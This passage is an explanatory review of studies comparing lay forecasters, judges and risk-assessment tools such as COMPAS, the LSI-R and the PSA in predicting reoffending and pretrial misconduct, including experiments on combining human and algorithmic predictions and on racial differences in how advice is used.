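| Southwestern state, probation | 1,954 | Return to jail or prison | 9% |

The first is the sample that Dressel and Farid used. The two state datasets include scores from the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), a risk tool that covers ten areas, such as criminal history, employment and substance use.

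Lin and colleagues asked participants to choose a probability from a 30-point scale instead of answering yes or no, and paid them more the closer their probabilities came to the outcomes. They counted anything above 50% as a prediction of rearrest. They told all participants the base rate and randomly assigned them to receive either feedback after each answer or no feedback. They fitted their own logistic regression to the facts that participants saw.

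On the original sample, participants who received feedback were 64% accurate, compared with 65% for COMPAS and 68% for the researchers' model. The 64% covers only each participant's last ten answers, after most of the learning, whereas Dressel and Farid's 62.1% covers all 50. Participants without feedback were 62% accurate, so the original finding held up even without the feedback that critics had said explained it. On the other three datasets, people were less accurate than both the existing tool and the researchers' model.

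### What feedback teaches

The gap was widest for violent crime. COMPAS and the researchers' model were both 89% accurate, while people were 83% accurate with feedback and 60% accurate without it.

Participants without feedback predicted far too many arrests, despite repeated reminders in the instructions of how rare these were. Suppose that 11 of 100 defendants are rearrested for a violent crime. A participant who predicts this for 41 people, including 6 of the 11, is right about those 6 and 54 of the others, or 60 in all. If the participant then learns to predict rearrest only for the five who seem most dangerous, and one of them is rearrested, the number of correct predictions rises to 86, although the participant may be no better than before at telling who is dangerous.

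Lin and colleagues found that people who received feedback became less likely to predict an arrest as the trials went on. They learned from the feedback how often defendants were not rearrested, which they had not learned from being told the base rate. Feedback made little difference on the original sample because the base rate there was 48%, so someone who expected about half of the defendants to be rearrested was already close to the truth.

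The 89% figure for COMPAS calls for the same caution. Predicting that no defendant would be rearrested for a violent crime would also have been right 89% of the time. The figure shows that COMPAS rarely raised false alarms, but it is no evidence that COMPAS could identify which defendants would be rearrested for a violent crime.

Accuracy and AUC can rank two forecasters in opposite orders. Suppose one of ten defendants is rearrested. A forecaster who gave that person a 90% chance of rearrest and everyone else 60% has a perfect AUC of 1.0 but is only 10% accurate, because all ten forecasts are above one half and so count as predictions of rearrest. A forecaster who gave everyone a 5% chance is 90% accurate but has an AUC of only 0.5.

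Dressel and Farid disagreed that feedback had made their experiment unrealistic. In Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*, Farid argued that judges and probation officers gather a lot of information about people over the years that online workers don't have. This experience could substitute for feedback if judges learned what happened to the people they released, but Lin and colleagues point out that they may never find out. A judge who hears only about people who are rearrested would also overestimate how common rearrest is.

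### Ten areas of a person's life

For the two state datasets, Lin and colleagues also varied how much participants knew. Some read a short description with age, sex and number of past arrests. Others read a longer one with a sentence on each of the ten areas in the LSI-R (for example, whether a drinking problem interfered with the person's work), in random order.

The longer descriptions made almost no difference to accuracy, for people or for the researchers' model. Few of these offenders had more than a 50% chance of rearrest or return to custody, so the best yes-or-no answer was nearly always no, however much a forecaster knew. But when judged by AUC, which measures how well forecasts rank people by risk, participants did about as well as the model only with the short descriptions. The longer ones improved the model's ranking but improved participants' ranking little or not at all.

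A further measure makes the gap easier to picture. Imagine a probation service that can supervise only half of its caseload closely and picks the half with the highest estimated risk. The table shows what share of the people who went on to reoffend would be in that half, when participants had the longer descriptions and no feedback:

| Dataset | Participants | LSI-R | Researchers' model |
|---|---|---|---|
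| Southwestern state | 58% | 74% | 80% |
| Midwestern state | 57% | 62% | 66% |

Choosing people at random would find 50% of those who were rearrested. The southwestern result is the stronger evidence for the LSI-R, because only about 90 people in the midwestern data were rearrested, so the five-point gap there between participants and the tool amounts to four or five people. The researchers' model had an advantage over the LSI-R in both states because they fitted it to other people from the same dataset, while the LSI-R was an existing tool.

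The extra information helped the model but did little for participants. It did not confuse them, since they ranked people about as well with it as without it. A regression estimates from past cases how much each fact should count and applies the same weights to everyone, whereas a participant has to judge how much a drinking problem matters compared with a steady job, and may weigh them differently from one case to the next.

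All the added facts were relevant, because they came from a risk tool. Real case files also contain irrelevant and misleading material, which might make people's forecasts worse. The files may also contain useful information that no risk tool records, but these experiments could not test whether people would notice it.

### Later comparisons

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that people's predictions are sometimes as accurate as those of algorithms and sometimes less accurate. It also repeats the objection to immediate feedback and notes that participants usually see only relevant facts, presented in the same form for every case.

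Several later projects used lay predictions to study how people and algorithms work together. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reuses the 20,000 judgments from Dressel and Farid's first wave. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) draws on a 2021 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, in which 531 online workers judged people sentenced in Pennsylvania. The workers' forecasts covered three years instead of two, and some workers saw a risk tool's prediction before answering.

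Researchers have also begun giving this task to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *AgenticSimLaw* (2026) has them debate, in a simulated juvenile courtroom, whether a young adult will be rearrested within three years. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), a language model's predictions of recidivism added nothing to what the recorded facts about each defendant explained. Those facts, even criminal history, predicted recidivism poorly in that dataset, so the model had little useful information. The study compared the model with statistical data, not with untrained people, so it does not update Dressel and Farid's result.

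### Which defendants each got wrong

In Dressel and Farid's study and the replication, untrained people came close to COMPAS in accuracy when they read a few highly predictive facts and about half of the defendants were rearrested. When rearrest was rare, they needed feedback to approach the tool's accuracy, and when more facts were useful, they ranked defendants by risk less well than the tool did. These results support a narrower claim than the 2018 headlines made.

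Equal accuracy does not show whether people and COMPAS could help each other, because that depends on how far their errors overlap. Dartmouth supplies the missing figure for the 2018 study: the majority votes and COMPAS agreed on 69.2% of the 1,000 defendants. Together with the two accuracies, this fixes the rest of the table:

| | COMPAS right | COMPAS wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Majority of people right** | 507 | 163 | 670 |
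| **Majority of people wrong** | 145 | 185 | 330 |
| **Total** | 652 | 348 | 1,000 |

The majority of people and the tool were both wrong about 185 of the 1,000 defendants, well above the roughly 115 expected if their errors were unrelated. Some of this overlap is probably due to defendants whose records were misleading, such as a young man with many convictions who was not rearrested. Only one of the two was right about another 308 defendants. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right about 815 of the 1,000. But the majority was right in 163 of the 308 disagreements (53%), so always siding with it in those cases would have been little better than choosing between the two at random.

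## Does combining lay and algorithmic predictions of reoffending beat the better of the two?

In the main experiments on this question, no combination of untrained people and a risk tool was significantly more accurate than the better of the two alone. Statistical models that merged people's votes with COMPAS scores were slightly more accurate than either alone, but the margin was small enough to be due to chance. People who saw a tool's forecast before giving their own became more accurate but remained less accurate than the tool.

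### Merging votes with COMPAS scores

Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, combined lay and algorithmic predictions using Dressel and Farid's data. For each defendant, they halved the number of the 20 workers who predicted rearrest, so 14 such predictions gave a human score of 7. This put the human score on roughly the same scale as COMPAS. They treated either score as a prediction of rearrest if it was 5 or more.

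The human and COMPAS scores seemed well suited to being combined. They were about equally accurate overall, but the human score did better on defendants who were rearrested (68% right, against 62% for COMPAS) and COMPAS did better on those who were not (69% against 64%). Their predictions differed for nearly a third of defendants.

Tan and colleagues tried three ways of combining them:

1. A weighted average, with weights learned from the data.
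2. A random forest, which pools the predictions of many decision trees. It predicted rearrest from both scores, the recorded facts about the defendant, and the workers' age, sex and race.
3. A model that learned which of the two scores to believe when they disagreed, which is a form of routing.

They fitted the models to 80% of the defendants, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this for ten random splits. These are the average AUCs, using the votes of workers who did not know the defendant's race:

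| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Random forest with recorded facts only | 0.69 |
| COMPAS alone | 0.71 |
| Human score alone | 0.72 |
| One of the two scores, picked at random | 0.72 |
| Random forest with both scores | 0.72 |
| Weighted average of both scores | 0.74 |
| Perfect chooser between the two scores | 0.85 |

The weighted average's AUC was 0.02 higher than the human score's, while AUCs typically varied by about 0.03 from split to split. There may still be a small real gain. Both methods were tested on the same defendants in each split, so the difference between them may have varied less than the AUCs did. But the gain disappeared when the researchers turned the scores into yes-or-no predictions. Accuracy, counting rearrested and other defendants equally, was 65% for the weighted average and 66% for the human score alone.

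The researchers also trained models only on the defendants about whom the two scores disagreed, where combining them could help most. On these cases COMPAS had an AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing, and the human score had an AUC of 0.56. The best combination reached 0.60, and a model that used the human score and the recorded facts, without COMPAS, reached 0.59. The models that learned which score to rely on reached 0.58 at most.

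### Disagreements that nobody could use

The perfect chooser reaches an AUC of 0.85 by using whichever score turned out to be right for each defendant. This requires knowing the outcome in advance, so the 0.85 is not evidence that the combined models could have done much better.

The accuracy of someone who always picks the right forecaster can be misleading, because it will be high whenever the two forecasters often disagree. If two people predicted reoffending by tossing coins, each would be right about half of the time, and they would disagree about half of the time. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right 75% of the time, although neither toss is related to whether the defendant reoffends. To use disagreement to make better predictions, a court would need some sign, before the outcome, of which forecaster is right.

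Tan and colleagues looked for such a sign in the defendants' records and found very little. People and COMPAS both relied mainly on age and the number of previous convictions. People gave more weight than COMPAS to convictions and to whether the charge was a felony, which helps explain why they sometimes disagreed. When only people predicted rearrest, the defendant was typically over 32 with two to five previous convictions. When only COMPAS did, the defendant typically had no previous convictions. But within each group, the defendants who were rearrested were similar to those who were not.

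In a hypothetical group of ten 35-year-old men with three convictions each, the workers predict that all ten will be rearrested, COMPAS predicts that none will be, and five are. A perfect chooser would get all ten right by using the workers' prediction for the five who are rearrested and COMPAS's for the other five. A real rule can't tell the two groups apart because their records are identical, so it will get about five right whichever prediction it uses.

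The defendants whom people and COMPAS both got wrong also resembled everyone else, while those whom both got right were at the extremes. Defendants whom both correctly expected to be rearrested averaged 7.9 previous convictions, and those whom both correctly expected not to be rearrested averaged 0.34.

Tan and colleagues suggest several reasons for the negative result. Rearrest is an imperfect measure of reoffending, the sample was small, the workers had no experience of criminal justice, and reoffending may be partly unpredictable. They also think the descriptions probably contained too few facts. A statistical model could use everything the workers read about a defendant, so the workers could contribute only a different way of weighing the same facts. The experiment therefore can't show what a person with additional information would add.

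### Forecasts made with a tool's help

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen studied decisions people made with an algorithm's advice, rather than combining separate human and algorithmic predictions. They built a risk tool from US Department of Justice records of 47,141 felony defendants released before trial, about 30% of whom were rearrested or missed court. The tool used age, type of offence, previous failures to appear, and the number of past arrests and convictions. Its AUC was 0.67, similar to that of tools used in American courts.

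In June 2018, 554 Mechanical Turk workers each read short descriptions of 25 defendants, including their race and sex. They estimated each defendant's chance of being rearrested or missing court, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. About 300 also saw the tool's forecast. Green and Chen scored each answer as one minus its Brier score, so a perfect forecast scores 1 and a constant 50% forecast scores 0.75.

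Participants who saw the tool's forecast predicted better than those who didn't, but worse than the tool alone, so the combination showed no complementarity. Participants averaged 0.756 without the tool and 0.786 with it, while the tool alone averaged 0.807. Seeing the forecast closed a little under 60% of the gap between unaided people and the tool. It also lowered the false positive rate from 17.7% to 14.8%, compared with 10.1% for the tool alone.

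Of the participants who saw the tool's forecasts, 23.7% scored higher than the tool on their 25 defendants, and 64.1% scored lower. As with the participants who beat FaceNet, luck explains some of these high scores, and Green and Chen did not retest the high scorers on new defendants. In a survey afterwards, 156 participants described how they had used the forecasts. The ten who said they had followed the tool completely averaged 0.81, the nine who had ignored it averaged 0.77, and those who had mixed its forecasts with their own judgment averaged 0.79. These groups are small, but Green and Chen found no evidence that any strategy did better than copying the tool.

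### Five ways to show the forecast

The shortfall might have come from poor presentation. Later in 2019, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested this with 1,156 new participants, who each judged 40 defendants from a set of 300. One group read only the facts. The others also saw the tool's forecast, in one of five ways:

- on its own, as in the earlier experiment
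- already filled in as the participant's answer, which the participant could change
- only after the participant had given a forecast, which the participant could then revise
- with an explanation listing the facts that had notably raised or lowered it
- on its own, but with the true outcome revealed after each answer

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| Facts only | 0.750 |
| Tool's forecast, with outcomes revealed | 0.751 |
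| Tool's forecast | 0.774 |
| Tool's forecast, after giving their own | 0.782 |
| Tool alone | 0.803 |

People were also more accurate with the filled-in or explained forecasts than with the facts alone, but neither was significantly better than the plain forecast. Participants in every group scored below the tool.

In this set, 32.3% of the defendants were rearrested or missed court, so someone who answered 30% for every defendant would have scored 0.781. The best group of participants only matched that score, even with the tool's help. In the earlier experiment, the same strategy would have scored about 0.79 if the defendants shown were typical of the full dataset, and participants who had the tool's help scored 0.786. Participants may still have used the descriptions to rank defendants sensibly but given forecasts that were too high or too extreme, which the Brier score penalises. The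 tool didn't predict very well either, beating the constant forecast by only about 0.02.

Participants who made their own forecast before seeing the tool's did best, partly because they learned from the tool as they went along. Their initial forecasts averaged 0.772, compared with 0.750 for people who had the same facts but never saw the tool. Revising those forecasts after seeing the tool's forecast for each defendant added another 0.010, so about two-thirds of the total gain was already present in the initial forecasts.

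Revealing outcomes removed almost all of the tool's benefit. Among participants who were shown outcomes, 42.9% of answers on the first defendant matched the tool's forecast. After they had seen one outcome, the share fell to an average of 26.4%, and answers moved towards 0% and 100%. Outcomes are all-or-nothing, and many participants seem to have started making forecasts that were too. Such forecasts earn less on average when the true chance of reoffending is, for example, 30%, because a forecast of 0% then earns an average of 0.70, compared with 0.79 for a forecast of 30%.

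Feedback had helped Lin and colleagues' participants, but part of the difference is due to the measure. Lin and colleagues used yes-or-no accuracy, which doesn't change when an estimate moves from 30% to 0%, because both count as predicting no reoffending.

### Few changed answers

In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019), 103 participants, all in the United States, predicted whether each of 50 defendants from Dressel and Farid's sample would commit a crime within two years. They then saw the yes-or-no prediction of a logistic regression trained on the Broward County file, and answered again. The study recorded both answers, so every change of mind can be counted. Participants read on screen that the program was right for 68% of defendants.

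Participants changed only 390 of their 5,150 answers, 340 to match the program's answer and 50 to depart from it. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, still below the program's 68%.

A rise of 1.4 points over 5,150 answers means that participants made about 230 corrections and 160 new errors. They could have gained much more. Before seeing the advice, they disagreed with the program 1,458 times, and the accuracy figures imply that the program was right about 930 of those times and the participant about 530. Always accepting the program's answer would have raised their accuracy to 68%. Choosing the correct answer in every disagreement would have raised it to about 78%, but that requires hindsight, as does Tan and colleagues' perfect chooser.

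The counts reported by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that participants who disagreed with the program were, if anything, more willing to accept a prediction of a new crime than a prediction of no new crime. Disagreements fell by 26%, from 309 to 229, after the program predicted a new crime, and by 18%, from 1,149 to 939, after it predicted none. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that predictions of no new crime had more effect, because participants changed 8.45% of their answers after those predictions and 5.7% after predictions of a new crime. But participants had expected more reoffending than the program did, so they disagreed with predictions of no new crime much more often and had more answers to change.

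The researchers then tried to make people use the advice more. Telling one group of 20 the true outcome after each case made no discernible difference, and paying another 20 for correct answers did not help either. Participants followed the advice more often only when the researchers paid them for agreeing with it. In the more successful of two such schemes, a participant earned £0.10 for agreeing with the program, gained £0.20 for disagreeing correctly and lost £0.50 for disagreeing wrongly. Accuracy under this scheme reached 64.5%, the highest of any group but still below the program's. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed moderate effects.

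Green and Chen's participants moved much further towards their tool's predictions than these participants did. The form of the answer probably explains some of the difference, because a participant who lowers a forecast from 90% to 60% would still give the same yes-or-no answer.

A related worry is anchoring, where people's estimates shift towards a number they have already seen. If anchoring were strong, a court could reduce the tool's influence by asking for the person's judgment before showing the score. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) tested this with online workers and reports that they did not anchor on the tool's predictions, though one experiment cannot rule out anchoring when scores are displayed differently. Green and Chen's results give a separate reason to ask for people's own forecasts first, because the participants who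 answered before seeing the score ended up the most accurate.

### Telling good forecasts from bad ones

Courts that use risk tools often assume that the person making the decision will notice when a score is wrong. Green and Chen cite *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court required a notice about the limitations of COMPAS and told courts to use discretion with each defendant's score. Green and Chen tested this assumption in both of their experiments.

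In *Disparate Interactions*, the tool's average score on a participant's 25 defendants ranged from 0.69 to 0.91, depending on which defendants the participant was given. Participants' ratings of the tool's accuracy were not significantly related to these scores. Participants who were more confident in their own forecasts were slightly less accurate, but among the pretrial participants in the later experiment, confidence did not predict accuracy.

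The inaccurate ratings in the earlier experiment are weak evidence that people can't judge the tool, because participants never saw any outcomes and so had almost no basis for rating it. The tool was also the same for everyone, and much of the variation in its accuracy between sets of 25 defendants must have been luck. The later experiment provides better evidence because one group saw the outcome after every answer. Their ratings of the tool were still unrelated to how well it had done on their 40 defendants.

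Green and Chen also checked whether participants relied more on the tool's better forecasts. Participants did not do so in any of the five pretrial groups, and in three groups they relied on the better forecasts less. But this test scores each forecast against a single outcome. Suppose the tool gives two defendants with identical records a 30% chance of rearrest, and one of them is rearrested. Its forecast scores 0.51 for that defendant and 0.91 for the other, though it was equally sensible in both cases. A participant who gave both forecasts the same weight would seem unable to tell good forecasts from bad ones.

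A fairer test would vary the tool's quality, as Carragher and Hancock did with face-matching systems. Green and Chen's participants all saw the same tool, so their results don't show whether people would notice that a risk tool was generally bad. The results do cast doubt on the idea that people with only a short description can pick out the individual cases a reasonable tool gets wrong.

### Responses to Black and White defendants

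Green and Chen's tool did not use race, but the participants could see it. To find out whether they treated the tool's forecasts differently depending on the defendant's race, the researchers measured its influence on each defendant's forecast:

influence = (average with tool − average without tool) / (tool's forecast − average without tool)

Suppose people without the tool give a defendant a 30% chance of reoffending, the tool's forecast is 50%, and people who see that forecast give 42%. The tool's influence is then (42 − 30)/(50 − 30), or 0.6. An influence of 0 means people ignored the tool, and 1 means they adopted its forecast.

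In the earlier experiment, the tool's average influence was 0.61. When its forecast was lower than participants' own, its influence was almost the same for Black and White defendants (0.61 and 0.60). When its forecast was higher, participants were more willing to raise their estimates on its advice for Black defendants (an influence of 0.68) than for White ones (0.54).

In these cases, the tool raised the average forecast by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for White defendants. This small difference was not statistically significant when the researchers compared averages for each defendant, but it was when they analysed every answer separately.

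Participants also predicted a higher risk than the tool did for 30.0% of Black defendants and 22.0% of White defendants, and a lower risk for 29.2% and 37.2%, respectively. Criminal records appear to explain much of this difference. Participants tended to go above the tool's forecast when a defendant had more arrests and convictions or had missed court before, and Black defendants in the data had more of all three. Once the researchers accounted for these factors, race had no significant relationship with how participants departed from the forecast. The tool's forecast already took the criminal record into account, so participants who raised it because of that record were counting the record twice.

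The explanations in the later experiment listed the facts that had pushed the forecast up, partly to prevent this double counting. On average, people who saw them still predicted a higher risk than the forecast for Black defendants and a lower risk for White defendants. The other four groups did the same, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance in the group that made their own forecast first.

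The group that answered first had by far the smallest gap, at 0.6 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for people who saw the plain forecast and 4.1 for those who saw outcomes. Its gap in influence was also smaller, at 0.07 compared with 0.38 for the plain forecast. The influence figures are not quite comparable, because the researchers measured this group's movement from each person's own first answer and the other groups' movement from the average answer of people without the tool. But they measured departures the same way for every group and found a similar improvement. Answering first was the best arrangement for both accuracy and equal treatment.

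The size of the racial difference is less certain than its direction. With the same plain display, the gap in influence was 0.14 in the earlier experiment and 0.38 in the later one. Tan and colleagues found a much smaller effect of race on votes cast without a tool. Compared with workers who did not know the defendant's race, those who did scored White defendants about 0.16 points lower on the ten-point scale and other defendants about 0.14 points higher. Different workers took part in the two conditions, so differences between the groups could explain some of this effect.

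### Groups and individuals

All of these participants worked alone, but panels make some decisions about offenders. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared how groups and individuals assessed the risk of reoffending with an AI model's help. Groups gave the AI more credit for correct decisions. Their decisions were also fairer by one standard, accuracy equality, which requires decisions to be correct equally often for different groups of defendants.

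Equal accuracy across groups is a fairly weak standard of fairness because it doesn't account for which kind of error each group suffers. COMPAS comes close to meeting it on Dressel and Farid's sample, where Tan and colleagues found it 68% accurate for Black defendants and 66% for White ones. But among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS wrongly flagged Black people as likely to reoffend far more often than White people. A panel's accuracy could be more equal across groups than an individual's, and its predictions could still lead to more Black defendants being jailed by mistake.

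## Do judges and other professionals improve on the risk scores they receive?

Most judges studied do not improve on the risk scores they receive, but a minority do. In one American city, nine in ten judges who overrode a pretrial tool did worse than the tool would have, and the rest did better. In a randomised trial in Wisconsin, a judge decided about as well with a risk score as without one, though always following the tool's recommendations would have led to more unnecessary cash bail.

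Judges may have more to add than online workers who read a few facts, because they see the defendant, hear the lawyers and read a file. They are also harder to study, because their decisions determine which outcomes researchers can observe.

### The defendants nobody released

Researchers can find out whether a released defendant missed court or was arrested again, but not what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which cases have a known outcome (a "label").

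In an illustrative group of 100 defendants, a judge releases 70. An algorithm that also released 70 would choose 60 of the same people, plus 10 whom the judge jailed. Of the 60 whom both would release, 9 miss court or commit a crime, as do 3 of the 10 whom only the judge releases. The judge's failure rate is therefore 12 out of 70, or 17%.

The algorithm's failure rate depends on how many of the ten people the judge jailed would have got into trouble if released. If none would have, the rate is 9 out of 70, or 13%. If all would have, it is 19 out of 70, or 27%. A researcher might estimate the number from released defendants of the same age with the same criminal record. If one in ten of those got into trouble, the algorithm's estimated rate would be 14%, apparently lower than the judge's. But the judge may have jailed these ten because of something outside the record, such as a threat made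 in the courtroom. If five of them would have got into trouble, the algorithm's rate would be 20%, higher than the judge's.

Comparing judges is one way to avoid guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released. In many courts, the judge on duty takes whatever cases come in, so over time all the judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Researchers can have an algorithm pick ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the strict judge released. Everyone in both groups was in fact released, so researchers know their outcomes.

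### An algorithm against New York's judges

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), the best-known study comparing judges with algorithms, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues built an algorithm from New York City bail cases heard between 2008 and 2013, using only information that judges had at the hearing. In a simulation, decisions based on the algorithm's predictions could have cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

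"Crime" here mainly means missing court. New York judges base these decisions on whether they expect the defendant to return to court (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*). The simulated gains also depend partly on assumptions about jailed defendants, so the comparison between lenient and strict judges is firmer evidence.

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. In their 2017 working paper, they concluded from this that judges respond to noise as if it were signal. A model of a judge captures how she usually responds to the facts on file, but not whatever else influenced her that day. If the model would make better decisions than she does, those other influences are making her decisions worse.

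Rambachan later estimated that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic errors when predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* (2024). The true share could be much higher, though not every judge necessarily makes such errors.

These studies compare an algorithm with judges who decided without it. They suggest that a good algorithm could help a judge, but they cannot show what judges would do with its forecasts.

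### Nine judges in ten

A judge may override a risk tool because she thinks its prediction is wrong for this defendant. She may also override it without disputing the prediction, because she thinks the court jails too many people.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) separated a judge's leniency from her skill in choosing whom to release by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80% of her defendants, they compare her with an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who differs from the algorithm only in being more lenient will match it, while one who releases different people will do better or worse depending on how well she chooses them.

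The comparison requires the misconduct rate of everyone in that lowest-scoring 80%, including those whom judges jailed. Angelova and colleagues estimated it from differences between judges, who receive cases more or less at random. Suppose that a judge who releases 80% of these low-scoring defendants sees 12% of them commit misconduct, and a judge who releases 90% sees 13%. Extending that trend to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 14%.

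This works only if the line continues in that way. The researchers tried several ways to extend it, including one that stopped at the most lenient judge and set upper and lower limits for the remaining defendants. The results were similar.

The data came from a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the country to adopt a pretrial risk tool. Its judges paid attention to the tool, releasing far fewer defendants once the score was high enough for it to recommend detention. But they often overrode it, for both low-scoring and high-scoring defendants. On average, their overrides raised the rate of pretrial misconduct (missing court or being arrested for a new crime) by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

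Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. About 20% could tell to some extent when the tool was wrong, but not well enough for their overrides to improve on it. Angelova and colleagues report the same shares in the *Review of Economic Studies* version of the paper.

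Some judges would beat the tool by luck, as some participants did in the experiments with faces, but the researchers adjusted their estimates for this. The top 10% of judges were more accurate with the tool than the tool was alone, but this still does not quite establish complementarity, because they might have been just as accurate without it. Every judge in the city had the tool, so the data do not show how any of them would have done unaided.

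### What the better judges did differently

A court could not easily have guessed who the better judges were, because they were similar to the others in leniency, demographics, political affiliation and years of experience. The one notable difference was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Both groups used the information that the algorithm also had in much the same way. They overrode the algorithm about as often, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. As Kleinberg had done, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the recorded facts. The better judges did better than the model of their own decisions, so whatever else they noticed was useful, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs.

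The weaker judges gave too much weight to some weak predictors, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to some strong ones. They set monetary bail more often and had worse results with the defendants released on it. The better judges were more likely to order treatment for addiction or counselling for mental health problems.

The weaker judges also overreacted to other defendants' cases. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to jail the low-risk defendants who came before them next. This did not detectably reduce misconduct rates.

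Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges about what mattered when they set monetary bail. The weaker judges gave much more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances. The researchers suggest teaching judges to concentrate on the most relevant facts that the tool leaves out. Nobody has shown that this would work, and the better judges may differ from their colleagues in ways that training cannot reproduce. The researchers call this part of their evidence suggestive.

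Public scrutiny does not seem to make judges better at using algorithmic recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) finds that just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed.

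### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The studies in New York and the mid-Atlantic city had to rely on existing differences between judges. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab instead randomized whether the court received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) at a person's first hearing, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the first real-world field experiment of its kind.

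The PSA uses a person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then combines the scores with local policy to recommend either cash bail or a "signature bond", which lets the person go without paying anything. A commissioner, whom most of the papers call a judge, makes the decision. Someone given cash bail can still go free by paying it, so the decision is not quite a choice between jail and release.

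Imai and colleagues found that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, went on to compare the judge alone, the judge with the PSA and the PSA alone. They used interim data on 1,891 first arrests, from about 40% of the cases in the trial. This is how often the judge and the PSA agreed:

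| Judge's decision | PSA's recommendation | Judge had not seen the PSA | Judge had seen the PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Seeing the PSA reduced disagreement from about 30% of cases to 25%. The judge set cash bail in about a quarter of cases in both groups, but seeing the PSA changed which defendants received it.

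Recommendations can have a larger effect in close cases. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that judges may follow the recommendation partly because it protects them from blame if a release goes wrong. If so, a judge could follow the tool more often without learning anything from it about the defendant.

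### Judge alone against judge with the score

Ben-Michael and colleagues looked at two kinds of error. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested for a new crime if released on a signature bond. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who is then arrested for a new crime. The researchers could not determine the total number of false positives because of the selective labels problem, but randomisation still let them estimate how much the PSA changes it.

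Imagine 1,000 cases in each group. Without the PSA, the judge gives signature bonds to 600 people who stay out of trouble and 150 who are rearrested. With it, the numbers are 610 and 145. Chance made the two groups alike, so each contains roughly the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If ten more of them received one, ten fewer must have received unnecessary cash bail. The change in total errors is then:

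change in errors = (145 − 150) − (610 − 600) = −15

In the real data, the PSA made no significant difference to false positives, false negatives or their total. The researchers describe these estimates as relatively precise, so the study is unlikely to have missed a large benefit.

The method assumes that arrested people did not know whether the judge had seen the PSA, since knowing might have changed their behaviour. It also assumes that the PSA in one case did not affect the judge's decision in the next. The second assumption is doubtful because Green and Chen's online participants learned from their risk tool and made better forecasts even before seeing its prediction for a new defendant. If the judge learned in the same way, decisions without the PSA would also have improved, hiding some of its benefit. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests partly to guard against carry-over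 between cases, and they cite evidence that it did not occur.

### The score alone

Nobody in Dane County received bail on the PSA's recommendation alone, so its accuracy is harder to establish. When the judge and the PSA disagreed, the outcome shows which of them was right only if the judge gave a signature bond and the PSA recommended cash bail.

The counts from the group without the PSA show what can still be learned. In 195 cases, only the PSA favoured cash bail. Suppose that a quarter of these people were rearrested, which was the rate in the data as a whole. The PSA would then have been right about 49 of them and wrong about 146. In another 89 cases, only the judge chose cash bail, and nobody knows what these people would have done on a signature bond. The two extremes are:

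| PSA's errors compared with the judge's | If all 89 would have stayed out of trouble | If all 89 would have been rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 57 more | 146 more |
| False negatives | 49 fewer | 40 more |
| All errors | 8 more | 186 more |

In this example, the PSA produces more unnecessary cash bail than the judge whatever the 89 would have done, but it might miss either more or fewer future arrests. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated tighter limits from the full data and likewise found that the PSA alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge, with no clear difference in false negatives.

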